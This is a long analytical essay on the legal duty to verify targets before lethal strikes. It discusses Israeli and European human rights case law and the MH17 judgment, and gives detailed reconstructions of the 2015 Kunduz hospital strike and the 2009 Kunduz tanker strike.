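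A thorough and independent investigation must follow an attack, examining how precisely the army identified its target and the circumstances of the attack, with compensation for innocent civilians in appropriate cases. In a 2013 report, Ben Emmerson, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, understood the investigation to mean one by a specially appointed commission whose findings the courts could review. Bobillier's *Drones* excerpts the report for an ICRC casebook.

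Finally, the expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate to the military advantage. Barak's example was a sniper firing from his porch. Soldiers may shoot back even if they hit a neighbour, but may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents.

These conditions come from different bodies of law. The court started from humanitarian law, as the more specific law for armed conflict, and held that human rights law could fill its gaps. Israeli public law applied alongside both. Humanitarian law supplies the rules on who is a civilian and when civilians lose protection. Barak took the preference for arrest from the Israeli principle of proportionality, which requires the state to choose the means that least harms a person's human rights. Humanitarian law contains no clear duty to try to arrest an enemy fighter before shooting him.

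An arrest attempt is also a ground check. Soldiers at a man's door can see his face, ask his name, and release him if they have come to the wrong house. But the judgment mostly allows killing where arrest is impossible or too dangerous, and in many of those places the army has no soldiers close enough to look. There it would have to rely on an informant or a partner force for the ground check, or go without one.

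### How close the judgment comes to requiring corroboration

Barak's wording is stricter than Article 57 in one respect. Article 57 concerns the attacker's effort, while "most thoroughly verified" describes the information itself, so an army that could not check its information must hold fire even if it had a good reason.

That standard is hard to meet with one source. Verifying a report usually means comparing it with other evidence, so an army with a single informant or a single intercepted call has hardly verified its information thoroughly. The investigation afterwards gives armies another reason to corroborate. If investigators ask how the army knew it had the right man, a file with one source shows only that the army believed that source.

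This is an inference, since the court named no method and didn't say how many sources an army needs, whether they have to be independent, or whether anyone has to see the target from nearby. Barak also quoted the ICRC's study of customary law, which calls for a careful assessment under the conditions and restraints of the particular situation. This restores some of the flexibility of "feasible".

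The judgment is also limited to attacks on people, so it does not settle how thoroughly an army must verify that a warehouse is a military target. The judges did not apply their test to any individual strike, so the judgment contains no example of evidence that passed or failed. Courts in other countries may find the reasoning persuasive, but the judgment does not bind them.

### Arbitrary killing

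Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty of 1966, forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, explained this rule in its *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. Such comments carry weight with courts and governments but do not bind states.

A killing that domestic law permits can still be "arbitrary" if it was unjust, unpredictable, unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate, or if the state ignored due process. The Committee allows police, and soldiers on law enforcement missions, to use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They may not use it to stop an escaping convict who poses no such threat. States must also have procedures for planning law enforcement operations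 to minimise the risk to life.

The Committee accepts that killing in armed conflict is generally not arbitrary if it complies with humanitarian law. It also holds that failing to apply the principle of precaution violates Article 6 when the failure puts civilians at risk. By that reasoning, an army that neglects its duty to verify a target breaches human rights law as well as Article 57.

The Committee goes further than humanitarian law by saying that states should, in general, disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify military targets and fighters and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. If states complied, outsiders could see whether an army uses a second check and where it comes from. But the Committee uses only "should" for disclosure, while its next sentence says that states "must" investigate suspected violations.

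### How the European Court reviews planning

The European Court of Human Rights applies a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 2 protects the right to life. Bereaved relatives can bring a case against a state in this court, as an Afghan father did over the 2009 Kunduz strike. The court examines how the authorities prepared an operation as well as what the soldiers did at the end. Two of its cases show how much the preparation can matter.

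*McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) concerned three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar in March 1988. The authorities believed the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. None of them had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

The court found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. The majority blamed the control and organisation of the operation. The authorities had decided not to stop the suspects at the border, had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had sent soldiers who would shoot to kill once they opened fire. The majority didn't blame the soldiers who fired, because they had honestly believed, with good reason, what their superiors told them.

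In Gibraltar, plenty of people on the ground were within metres of the suspects and recognised them correctly. They were wrong about the bomb because the ground check lacked independence and expertise. A soldier with no expertise in explosives or radio equipment looked over the parked car from the outside, thought its aerial suspicious, and reported a possible car bomb. His report reached the others as confirmation of what they had already heard at their briefing. When a suspect moved a hand, the soldiers thought the suspect was reaching for a button. More observers with the same briefing would probably have made the same mistake.

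In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the court applied this approach to a large military operation. In February 2000, Russian forces bombed the Chechen village of Katyr-Yurt after fighters had entered it. Zara Isayeva's son and three of her nieces died as the family tried to leave. The court accepted that Russia had a legitimate reason to act against the fighters. But the commanders had known that fighters might come, and they still used heavy unguided bombs in a populated village without first evacuating the civilians. The court held that the commanders had not planned or carried out the operation with the care that the right to life requires.

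Russia had declared no state of emergency in Chechnya and had not suspended any of its duties under the Convention, so the judges assessed the bombing under ordinary peacetime law, although it was plainly part of a war. The commanders in *Isayeva* correctly believed that fighters were in the village, so a second check on that point would have changed nothing. The planners had neglected the civilians there.

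### Strikes outside armed conflict

Outside armed conflict, the policing standard applies in full. According to Emmerson's report, which Bobillier excerpts, a state may then use deadly force only if it is strictly necessary and proportionate, is meant to prevent an immediate threat to life, and is the only way to do so. Killing can almost never be the main purpose of an operation. Within an armed conflict, Emmerson considered a list of individual military targets lawful if it rested on reliable intelligence.

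Suppose a drone follows a car along an empty road, and an intercepted call identifies the driver as the commander of an armed group. In an armed conflict with that group, this may be enough for an attack if the identification is sound. Outside an armed conflict, the state would also have to show that he was about to kill someone and that only killing him would prevent it. A phone signal and a video feed can help establish who he is and where he is going, but they seldom establish what he will do there, and they cannot show whether police could have stopped the car at the next junction.

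Longer surveillance normally improves a remote check, but here it can also weaken the state's case. If a crew has watched a man for three days, the state has to explain why nobody arrested him in that time.

Sensor data alone could still be enough in rare cases. Live video of a gunman shooting into a crowd shows the threat and its urgency, and the police don't need to know his name. Strikes on people an intelligence agency has selected in advance seldom meet these conditions.

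The legality of a strike therefore depends heavily on whether an armed conflict exists, and states disagree about how to decide. The usual tests for a conflict with a non-state group are how intense the fighting is and how well organised the group is. In 2013 the United States considered itself in a single conflict with al-Qaida and associated forces, and recognised no express territorial limit to it. The ICRC objected that this would make the whole world a potential battlefield. In its view, humanitarian law does not permit attacks on people in states outside the conflict, even if they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Killing the driver on the empty road could therefore be lawful under the American view but arbitrary under the ICRC's, even on the same evidence.

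This dispute concerns many deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 2,300 people killed by American drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2014, and identified 420 of them as civilians, according to *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework* by Heyns, Akande and colleagues. Outsiders can't tell how carefully anyone verified these targets. Emmerson found that the involvement of the CIA, which neither confirms nor denies its operations, made transparency almost impossible.

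The consent of the country where the strike takes place does not lower the standard. Heyns and colleagues argue that a government may allow foreign drones into its airspace but cannot waive the right to life of people there, because states owe that duty to individuals and not only to one another. They also argue that self-defence may justify using force on another state's territory but does not excuse killing the wrong person there.

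### Do the treaties apply to strikes abroad?

States that carry out strikes abroad have often argued that their human rights treaties don't apply there. The Covenant protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long held that a person must meet both conditions, so on its reading the Covenant doesn't protect a man whom an American drone kills in Yemen.

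The UN Human Rights Committee reads the clause far more broadly. In its view, a state's duties extend to everyone over whose enjoyment of the right to life it exercises power or effective control, including people abroad whom its military activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. That would cover the target of almost any planned strike. The main objection is that if being able to kill someone amounts to having jurisdiction over him, the words "subject to its jurisdiction" no longer limit a state's duties when it uses lethal force.

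The European Court used to be more cautious. In *Banković v. Belgium* (2001), it held that people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade had not been within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), it held that a state generally has no such jurisdiction during the active phase of a war, when armies are fighting for control amid chaos. But a state that takes someone into custody abroad owes him human rights protection because it controls him.

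Under the older, more cautious European cases, an army that sends soldiers to seize a suspect takes on human rights duties towards him, but one that bombs him from several kilometres up may not. Sending an observer who only watches from across the street probably wouldn't create these duties, but sending a patrol to stop the man and question him might. An army can therefore take on the most legal obligations by using the check that is least likely to get the wrong person killed.

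A separate objection, that humanitarian law entirely displaces human rights law in battle even where the treaties apply, has lost most of its support. Emmerson thought it reasonably well settled that the ban on arbitrary killing still applies in war, but that the targeting rules of humanitarian law determine what counts as arbitrary. The Committee calls the two bodies of law complementary.

This weaker form of the objection still has some force. If humanitarian law supplies the test, human rights law usually won't require an army to identify a target in battle more reliably than Article 57 does. It mainly adds procedures, such as an investigation, disclosure and, in Europe, a court where relatives can bring a claim. Barak's preference for arrest goes further, because it limits which attacks the army may carry out. But he based that preference on domestic law and thought arrest most practical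 under occupation, so it only weakly supports a general rule for a moving front line.

### MH17 and the war in Ukraine

On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), applied the right to life to a failure to verify a target. The case joined three applications by Ukraine, from 2014, 2016 and 2022, with one by the Netherlands from 2020 (Khachatryan, *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, 2025). The Dutch application concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The missile was fired from territory that pro-Russian forces held in eastern Ukraine.

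All 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber, its highest formation, held Russia responsible. According to FlightGlobal, they accepted that the crew had fired at the aircraft intentionally, most likely believing it was a military one. The court said in a press summary that those responsible had taken no measures to verify the target or protect the people on board.

*Analysis of the ECtHR Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), from the Ukrainian legal group ULAG, traces the court's reasoning. The court first considered the weapon, which was so destructive that those on board had no chance of survival. It then applied humanitarian law, which required the attackers to identify the aircraft and verify that it was a military objective. Because the planners had not included steps to do this, as they should have, the court treated the attack as indiscriminate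 and as an intentional taking of life, even though the missile crew had probably made a mistake.

This makes the duty to verify part of the right to life, and failing to verify is enough for a violation. It offers much less guidance on what check would have been sufficient. Nobody could have inspected an airliner up close at cruising altitude, so the missing step might have been entirely remote, such as comparing the radar contact with civilian air traffic. The crew had only one reading of one object, so the court did not have to decide whether a second sensor would have been enough or whether a person had to confirm what the sensor showed.

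The judges also addressed both objections to applying human rights law in war. On jurisdiction, they declined to extend the reasoning of *Georgia v. Russia (II)* to Russia's attacks after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. ULAG reports that they based this on Russia's military operations since 2014 to maintain and expand its control, and its preparations to annex and subjugate the rest of Ukraine. People harmed by Russia's attacks therefore came under its jurisdiction, even in places its troops did not hold.

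The court held that humanitarian law never completely displaces the Convention, though judges should use humanitarian law to interpret Convention rights in wartime. According to JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025), the court examined whether Russia had taken all feasible precautions before its attacks, and treated that duty as part of the right to life. Relatives who complain to the court about a wartime strike can now rely on the same standard that Article 57 sets.

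The court had little from Russia to weigh against Ukraine's evidence. Russia's last communication to the court was dated 10 March 2022, and the Convention stopped binding Russia that September. So the judges did not have to assess a military's detailed account of what its sensors had shown, whom it had asked, and why it could not wait.

The ruling on jurisdiction may also be narrower than it first appears, because it rests on years of military operations and a plan to take over a neighbouring country. A state that fires a single missile at a man abroad, without seeking to control the territory, could argue that *Banković* still covers its case.

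## How ground controllers and aircrews confirm a target, and the Kunduz hospital strike of 2015

An aircrew flying close air support, which means attacking targets near friendly troops, normally works with a controller on the ground, unlike the missile crew that destroyed MH17. A mistake can kill those troops, so armies have a routine to confirm that the controller and the crew mean the same target before anyone fires. This routine is the closest thing armies have to a standing procedure for combining a ground check with a remote one.

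The ground commander decides whether to use aircraft. According to a U.S. Marine Corps lesson on close air support, this responsibility belongs to the lowest level of ground command unless a more senior commander has kept it. The controller clears the aircraft to attack, and the crew finds the target and fires. *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), a NATO standard, distinguishes the controller from the forward observer, who calls for supporting fire and reports from among the forward troops but is not considered qualified to control an air attack. The soldier with the best view may therefore have to report what he sees to a controller who sees less.

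### Describing the target and repeating it back

In American practice the controller usually begins with the general situation, including the enemy, friendly troops and threats to the aircraft. He then reads a nine-line brief in a fixed order, covering the aircraft's approach, the target's elevation, description and location, how it will be marked, where the nearest friendly troops are, and how the aircraft should leave. *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the American joint doctrine on close air support, sometimes allows controllers to shorten the lines on the approach.

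The crew repeats the critical items, normally the elevation, the location and any restrictions on the attack, and the controller compares them with what he sent. This catches a misheard digit, but it doesn't show that the controller had the right coordinates or that the crew's camera is pointing at them.

The next step depends on the method of attack. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, the crew does not have to find the target by eye or camera, so the coordinates must be very precise. In a "bomb on target" attack, the crew does have to find it, and the controller and crew must establish that they are looking at the same thing, which doctrine calls correlation. The controller usually starts with something unmistakable from the air, such as a river bend or a large crossroads, waits until the crew has found it, and then works down to smaller features. For a warehouse, "the long roof with a hole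 at the north end" would be a useful description, while "a walled building with a gate" might fit many buildings in the town. As with any observer, it helps if the crew describes what it sees in its own words, because a question that contains the answer adds little.

The controller can stop the attack, and the crew can decline to fire. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, any participant can end an attack by calling "abort" three times over the radio.

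### What the controller can see

American doctrine has three types of control. Under Type 1, the controller must see both the target and the attacking aircraft. Under Type 2, he still clears each attack separately but may be unable to see the target, the aircraft or both. Under Type 3, one clearance covers several attacks within set limits. A controller who cannot see the target must rely on a video feed or on someone else's report.

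These sources differ in how easily the controller can match his target to the crew's, and in how much new evidence he adds.

| The controller relies on | Matching his target to the crew's | Independence from the crew's camera |
|---|---|---|
| His own eyes | Takes some talking, because a street looks different from the air | High |
| The crew's own video | Nearly automatic | None |
| Video from another aircraft | Requires comparing coordinates and features | Partial, because both cameras look from above |
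| Another person's report | Hardest, because that person may never speak to the crew | High if that person has seen the target, otherwise unknown |

A shared video feed lets the ground controller and the aircrew confirm that they mean the same target, but the controller is then checking the same images as the crew, not making a separate check from the ground. A controller who relays another person's report may add independent evidence, but he can answer the crew's questions only by asking somebody else. In Kunduz, the controller was relaying such a report, and the crew didn't know it.

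### Kunduz on the night of 2 October 2015

Taliban fighters captured Kunduz, a city of about 300,000 people in northern Afghanistan, on 28 September 2015. The city is the capital of the province where a 2009 air strike on two fuel tankers killed civilians. American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in on the night of 30 September and set up a defensive position in the provincial police chief's compound. They expected to stay for 24 hours but were still there on the third night, after repeated attacks and very little sleep.

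Three American generals from outside Afghanistan later investigated the strike. Their findings are in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which the military released in April 2016 without many names and exact times. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, issued at the same time, the team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. It also had the gunship's video and the crew's recorded conversations.

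An Afghan unit planned to clear a compound belonging to the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence service, about 500 metres southwest of the police compound. The Afghans said the Taliban held the intelligence compound. A trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) was about 400 metres further on, treating wounded people from both sides.

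The aircraft assigned to support the Americans was an AC-130U gunship, a large plane that circles its target and fires from its side. It took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft already supporting them had used up its ammunition. The crew missed their briefing and left with only the ground force's location, call sign and radio frequency. They had no map of the planned operation and no list of protected sites.

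At 18:47 an officer at the air headquarters emailed the crew updated material that included the hospital's location. The email did not arrive, and nobody at headquarters checked whether it had. At 21:09 the aircraft's data link failed, so the crew could no longer receive email and its commanders could not watch the aircraft's video. Voice radio still worked, as the investigators pointed out, so someone could have read out the hospital's coordinates.

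### Correct coordinates that led to a field

The crew over Kunduz moved to a wider orbit to avoid a threat from the ground, and the wider orbit made its sensors less accurate. The controller then radioed the correct coordinates of the Afghan unit's objective, and the navigator repeated them back correctly. But from that distance the camera settled on an open field about 330 metres west of the compound.

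The television camera operator searched nearby for something that looked more like a target and found a large complex, which was in fact the hospital, about 300 metres from the field. Another crew member entered the complex's position in the fire control system.

The navigator told the controller that the coordinates led to a field and that the crew could see a large complex 300 metres to the southwest. The navigator asked whether the complex was the objective. The controller asked the ground commander, who asked the Afghans, and about 15 seconds later the controller replied that it was.

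This answer could not have done much to confirm the target. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's investigators visited the police compound and found that buildings completely blocked the view of both the hospital and the real objective. The crew also hadn't passed on the coordinates of the complex, so nobody on the ground could look it up. The Afghans may well have thought "a large complex" fairly described the place they had in mind.

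The controller also did not tell the crew that he couldn't see the target, or that its coordinates and description came from the Afghans. At one point he spoke of what "your sensor is on right now", which gave the impression that he was watching the aircraft's video. He wasn't watching it, apparently because the ground force lacked batteries for the viewing equipment.

After watching the hospital for eight minutes, the crew reported nine people there. Within a minute, the controller answered that the Taliban controlled the compound and that all nine were therefore hostile. That answer applied the Afghans' report about the intelligence compound to people at the hospital, whom nobody on the ground had seen. The nine were mostly walking about or sitting, but the crew never told the ground commander what they were doing.

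### A description that fitted the wrong compound

The crew soon had a good chance to catch the mistake. The aircraft moved back directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate, and the television operator entered the coordinates again. This time the camera pointed at the real objective, a hardened building that he thought might be a county prison. He told the crew he wanted to be completely sure they had the right compound before they declared anyone hostile.

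The controller then said he was very confident in his coordinates. The navigator replied that they led to an open field, which was true only of the earlier reading. So the controller never learned that his coordinates now pointed to a second compound. From then on the crew relied on a verbal description instead.

The description mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. When asked, the controller said the gate was on the north side. The hospital had a vehicle gate with a covered overhang on its north side, while the intelligence compound's only vehicle gate was on the south. The crew discussed whether the overhang could count as an arch, decided that it could, and settled on the hospital. One member later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the objective.

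A description helps to choose between two places only if it fits one better than the other. In probability terms, a description *D* multiplies the odds in favour of compound A over compound B by

P(*D* | A) / P(*D* | B).

For an outer wall and several buildings this ratio must have been close to 1, and a note in the report acknowledges that the description matched a typical Afghan urban area. Only the gate clearly distinguished the two compounds, and it was evidence for the wrong one, the hospital. The coordinates were evidence against the hospital, because they would have had to be wrong by about 400 metres for it to be the target, and the controller had just vouched for them.

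The detail about the gate had also passed from an Afghan to an interpreter, then to the ground commander, then to the controller, who radioed it to the navigator. A mistake at any step could have put the gate on the wrong side, and nobody in the aircraft could question the Afghan who had described it.

Krebs (2023), in *Above the law*, a study of American and Israeli military investigations, argues that the benefits of aerial images can keep users from noticing their blind spots, and that confirmation bias can lead users to misread the images. Something like this probably happened in the gunship. The crew had been watching the hospital for some time and had already heard the controller confirm it as the target, so they could mistake an overhang for an arch. The camera was working, and it showed the buildings clearly enough for the crew to make out their shapes.

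### The decision to fire

The controller's instructions were hard to interpret. He asked the crew to "soften the target" for the Afghan force. When the navigator asked what this meant, the controller spoke of destroying any targets of opportunity that might get in the force's way. The television operator told his colleagues that the controller was being very vague. Crew members discussed what a "target of opportunity" was, but they did not settle it with the controller.

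The ground commander said afterwards that he had believed the Afghan convoy was under fire near the objective. He had seen its position on a display and heard automatic gunfire to the west, and an Afghan contact had called and said "strike now". But the convoy was at the north end of the airfield, about nine kilometres short of the compound, and nobody was shooting at it. The gunship had been following it with a second camera. The investigators called the commander's account implausible and internally inconsistent.

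At about 02:02 the controller passed on the commander's request to attack, citing self-defence when the navigator asked what authorised it. The crew also asked him to confirm that the target was the large T-shaped building in the centre of the compound. Because the crew had supplied the description, he only had to say yes. He did so and cleared them to fire. Neither he nor the commander had seen either compound, and according to the report they again relied on the Afghans.

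The investigators found that the navigator's leading communication and the controller's non-standard language both contributed to the misidentification. They also found that the controller gave neither a close air support brief nor the alternative format, a call for fire. A proper brief would have put the description and the coordinates side by side. It might still have failed, because the crew had already repeated the correct coordinates while looking somewhere else. A better safeguard would have been for the navigator to read out the coordinates of the building under his camera, so that the controller could see they didn't match the target's.

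### The no-strike list

The hospital had been on the American military's no-strike list since 28 October 2014. On 29 September 2015, during fighting in the city, MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to the military again. At least 35 people received them by email before the strike. The ground commander acknowledged that someone at his headquarters might have given them to him during the fighting.

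This information did not protect the hospital, for several reasons. The approval process for operations did not require planners to check the list, and those who approved the Kunduz plans had not checked it. The crew had no copy and did not radio for one. Headquarters staff with access to the list did not know where the gunship was aiming.

The last of these may have mattered most. A no-strike list protects a building only if someone checks the target's location against the list. The ground commander had the coordinates of the intelligence compound, so checking those would have shown at most that a hospital was nearby. Between 01:00 and 02:07, only the crew knew the coordinates of the compound it was watching, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan.

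At 02:07 a crew member finally radioed these coordinates to headquarters, but he used the wrong procedure, and nobody acknowledged the message or plotted the position. The aircraft fired its first round at 02:08. During the attack, an officer compared the coordinates with a headquarters map and found that they matched the hospital.

Staff had put two MSF flags on the roof, but no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night. The investigators thought such a symbol might have prevented the strike. They also thought the hospital's bright lighting should have raised questions, since people in the city knew that military aircraft were overhead. At least one crew member had watched the building on an earlier mission without realising it was a hospital.

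### Thirty minutes of firing

The gunship fired 211 rounds at the main building and the people around it over 30 minutes and 8 seconds. From 02:19, less than halfway through that period, MSF staff and a UN office told several commands that the hospital was under attack.

Special operations headquarters at Bagram asked the gunship crew for its coordinates and, two minutes later, whether it was hitting a large compound south of its target. In one recorded message, headquarters named the Kunduz Trauma Center and asked the crew to verify that it had hit only armed people to the north. The answer was that all the fire had landed in and around the T-shaped building. Headquarters and the crew had both assumed that the gunship's target and the hospital were different places, and the answer did not make either side stop.

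This exchange is hard to reconcile with the finding that no one in the crew knew at any point during the attack that they were firing on a hospital. The crew may have thought the question was about another building. But a message that mentioned a hospital during an attack should have been reason enough to pause.

According to the investigators, people at headquarters realised at 02:25 that the site was a hospital. At 02:33 an officer who had rechecked the position with MSF's country director told the operations centre outright that it was a hospital. Nobody there ordered the gunship to cease fire. Instead, an officer called the ground commander, whose controller passed on the order at 02:38. People at headquarters spent several minutes establishing which building was burning, even though participants in an air attack may be free to call an abort.

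### How far the error was one of matching

The remote check and the ground report each contained accurate information. The crew's camera showed the hospital and people there who did nothing hostile. The Afghans gave correct coordinates for the intelligence compound. The error came from treating the Afghans' claim about the compound as confirmation of what the camera showed at the hospital.

The two checks started from separate sources, but nobody on the ground observed the hospital independently. The crew proposed the complex southwest of the field, and later the T-shaped building, as the target. The ground force agreed each time, so the crew received several confirmations without any new observation of the place it was about to attack.

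The situation also did not require haste. The crew watched the hospital and the friendly forces for 68 minutes before firing. The investigators found that the target was not time-sensitive, that the aircraft had recently refuelled, and that the crew had time to check with several commands. The urgency came from the ground commander, who said he believed the convoy was under fire, and from the Afghan who asked him to strike at once. The crew could see that the convoy was not in danger.

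Better matching would have led the crew to the right building and spared the hospital, but the attack would still have been unlawful, and the crew would still have lacked positive identification. Neither the hospital nor the intended compound had shown any sign of a hostile act. The ground commander had no authority to order preparatory fire on a building before an Afghan raid, and under the command's rules he could not declare people hostile on the Afghans' word alone. U.S. Central Command describes the intended target as an insurgent-controlled site, but the investigators concluded that neither the ground commander nor the aircraft commander could reasonably have believed that either compound was a lawful military objective.

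### Findings, discipline and the call for an independent inquiry

The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded, all of them non-combatants. The hospital had been treating Taliban fighters, but wounded fighters in a hospital are not lawful targets, and no specific intelligence report confirmed that insurgents were using it as a command post or weapons store. In its later reaction to the report, MSF (2016) counted 42 dead, including 14 of its own staff. U.S. Central Command repeated the figure of 42 but said it relied mainly on MSF for casualty numbers and had not verified them independently.

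The report blamed failures of leadership at many levels. It found that the ground commander and the aircrew had broken their rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, and that the crew had not taken feasible precautions to protect people it could not identify as fighters. The investigators cited Article 57 in a footnote, although the United States is not a party to the Protocol.

The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline. General John Campbell, who then commanded American forces in Afghanistan, dealt with 12 of them through measures that included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. General Joseph Votel, who then led U.S. Special Operations Command, received the cases of five who had returned to the United States, including one officer whom Campbell had already removed. Four received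 letters of reprimand or admonishment from Votel's command. The fifth received a written reprimand from the Army's special operations command and had to recertify in his job. Three aircrew members also had to go before boards to review their flight certification.

Campbell and Votel kept all these measures administrative because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed. U.S. Central Command also said that the violations did not amount to a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts". The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) said this view conflicted with some interpretations of international law. In *Galić* (2003), for example, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, a prosecutor would have had to show that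 someone knowingly disregarded a serious risk of hitting civilians, and the television operator's doubts would have been relevant evidence. The investigators found that the ground commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by using offensive fire without authority, but he did not know that the target was a hospital.

MSF had far less information about how the strike came about. It based its review on 60 debriefings of staff, along with photographs, emails and phone records. Its general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed "conducted with a purpose to kill and destroy", but that MSF did not know why, because it did not have the view from the cockpit or know what had happened in the chain of command. Half an hour of accurate fire on one building would look deliberate to anyone inside it. The crew did mean to hit that building, but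 the recordings support the finding that they mistook it for a different one. MSF's staff also put the attack at about an hour, roughly twice the length that U.S. Forces-Afghanistan established.

On 7 October 2015, four days after the strike, MSF called for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under Additional Protocol I. The commission offered its services but needed the consent of the governments involved. When MSF (2015) published its *Initial MSF internal review* on 5 November, neither the United States nor Afghanistan had agreed.

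The published military report is unusually detailed and harsh on the people involved, which makes a whitewash less likely. But Campbell, who commanded the American forces in Afghanistan, appointed the investigators, approved their main findings and disciplined most of those involved. He had also led a video conference on 30 September about retaking Kunduz, which left one officer believing that failure was not an option. The investigators later listed pressure for success among the risks of the operation. An outside commission could have examined Campbell's part in creating that pressure, but only if the American military had shared its classified recordings.

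## The Kunduz fuel tanker strike of 2009

In 2009, six years before the hospital strike and near the same city, a German colonel ordered American aircraft to bomb a crowd around two stolen fuel tankers on a sandbank. The camera footage of the sandbank matched the description from a person on the ground, whereas in 2015 the gunship's camera was aimed at a different place from the one the Afghans had reported. The colonel concluded that everyone in the crowd was an insurgent, but many were villagers collecting fuel.

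The sequence of events follows the facts in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021). Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base at Kunduz, gave his version to a parliamentary inquiry in February 2010, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll* (2010) records it. He testified voluntarily while prosecutors were looking into his conduct, so he had reasons to present his decision well, but his testimony is also the best evidence of what he thought he knew.

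### The night of 3 to 4 September

On 3 September 2009 Taliban fighters hijacked the two tankers and killed one of the drivers. When they tried to cross the Kunduz River, both tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from the German base. The fighters brought in people from nearby villages to drain fuel so that the tankers could move again.

An informant told the base about the hijacking at around 20:00. At 21:55 the Germans sent an American B-1 bomber, which had been looking for a wrecked German lorry, to search for the tankers. It found them at about 00:15. Its video showed the two tankers, several other vehicles and many people.

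Klein watched the video in the command post of Task Force 47, a German special forces unit on the same base. His ground controller was working there because the unit had a bigger screen and better equipment. He was several kilometres from the target and saw only what the aircraft sent him. The ground check relied entirely on the informant, whom one of the task force's intelligence officers questioned through an interpreter.

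At about 00:30 the informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that there were no civilians on the sandbank. According to Klein, the informant also named four Taliban leaders who were there with their groups. The controller and the intelligence officer asked whether Klein wanted the B-1 to attack. He said no because he did not yet know enough, and he dismissed the crew's proposal to drop eight 500-pound bombs as absurd.

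The B-1 left at 00:48 to refuel. At about 01:00 Klein declared "troops in contact", which normally means that soldiers are fighting the enemy, and two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later. While the controller and the pilots discussed bombs, Klein had the intelligence officer ring the informant repeatedly. Each time the informant said that only insurgents were present. Klein turned down the pilots' offer to fly low over the tankers and scatter the people around them, then approved the strike. Two 500-pound bombs hit the sandbank at 01:49, 94 minutes after the B-1 had found the tankers. The dead included Abdul Bayan, aged 12, and Nesarullah, aged 8, the sons of a local man named Abdul Hanan.

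### What the informant knew

Klein did not know who the informant or the interpreter was. The intelligence officer made the calls outside the command post, so Klein could not hear them. Klein told the inquiry that this was ordinary practice for protecting sources. The arrangement meant he received a summary of a translation and could not judge how confident the informant sounded or ask him anything directly.

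Klein believed the informant could see the sandbank because almost all of the man's descriptions of the stuck tankers, the vehicles brought to pull them out and people's movements matched what Klein saw on the screen. That was a reasonable guess, but someone on the phone to a friend at the river could have given the same descriptions. Buchholz, Höger and colleagues (2011), in *Die Katastrophe von Kundus*, write that nobody at the base asked the informant where he was, how he knew what he reported, or how he told fighters from civilians. They were members of parliament for the Left Party, which opposed the war, and they rely partly on their party's dissent from the inquiry's report. Klein's testimony is compatible with their account on this point, since he mentions the repeated question about civilians but no question about the informant's position. He does say he asked the intelligence officer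 about other informants and electronic surveillance.

According to Klein, the intelligence officer spoke to the informant seven more times after the first report. These conversations could have revealed a change, such as villagers arriving after midnight, but they could not correct a mistake the informant had made from the start, because the answers all came from him and were not independent checks.

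Whether there were any civilians at the tankers may also have been a poor question to ask the informant. Klein told the inquiry that the people there were insurgents and their direct supporters, and that the Taliban leaders had called in sympathisers to help. But the German federal prosecutor later accepted that people who helped to free the tankers, or who came to take fuel for themselves, were legally civilians taking no direct part in hostilities. An informant who counted anyone helping the Taliban as one of them could have given an honest but wrong answer. Asking him who the people were and what each group was doing would have taken no more time than repeating the question.

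The informant who said there were no civilians at the scene may also have mentioned one. The Local, relaying *Der Spiegel*'s report on a classified NATO investigation, wrote that he had said one of the kidnapped drivers was still alive there. The task force's translator reportedly told NATO investigators this. One civilian's presence does not by itself make an attack unlawful, but if the report is right, the remark was a warning that the informant's answer was unreliable, and someone should have asked what he meant by "civilian".

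### Why the match with the video misled

Klein and the prosecutor both took the match between the informant's account and the video as a reason to believe him. But the video supported only his account of where the tankers were and of vehicles and people moving about. The prosecutor himself pointed out that Taliban fighters dressed like civilians, so the pilots could not have helped to tell them apart. Seventy fighters on the sandbank would have looked much the same on video as twenty fighters and fifty villagers. The video therefore gave almost no support to the informant's claim about who was standing next to the tankers.

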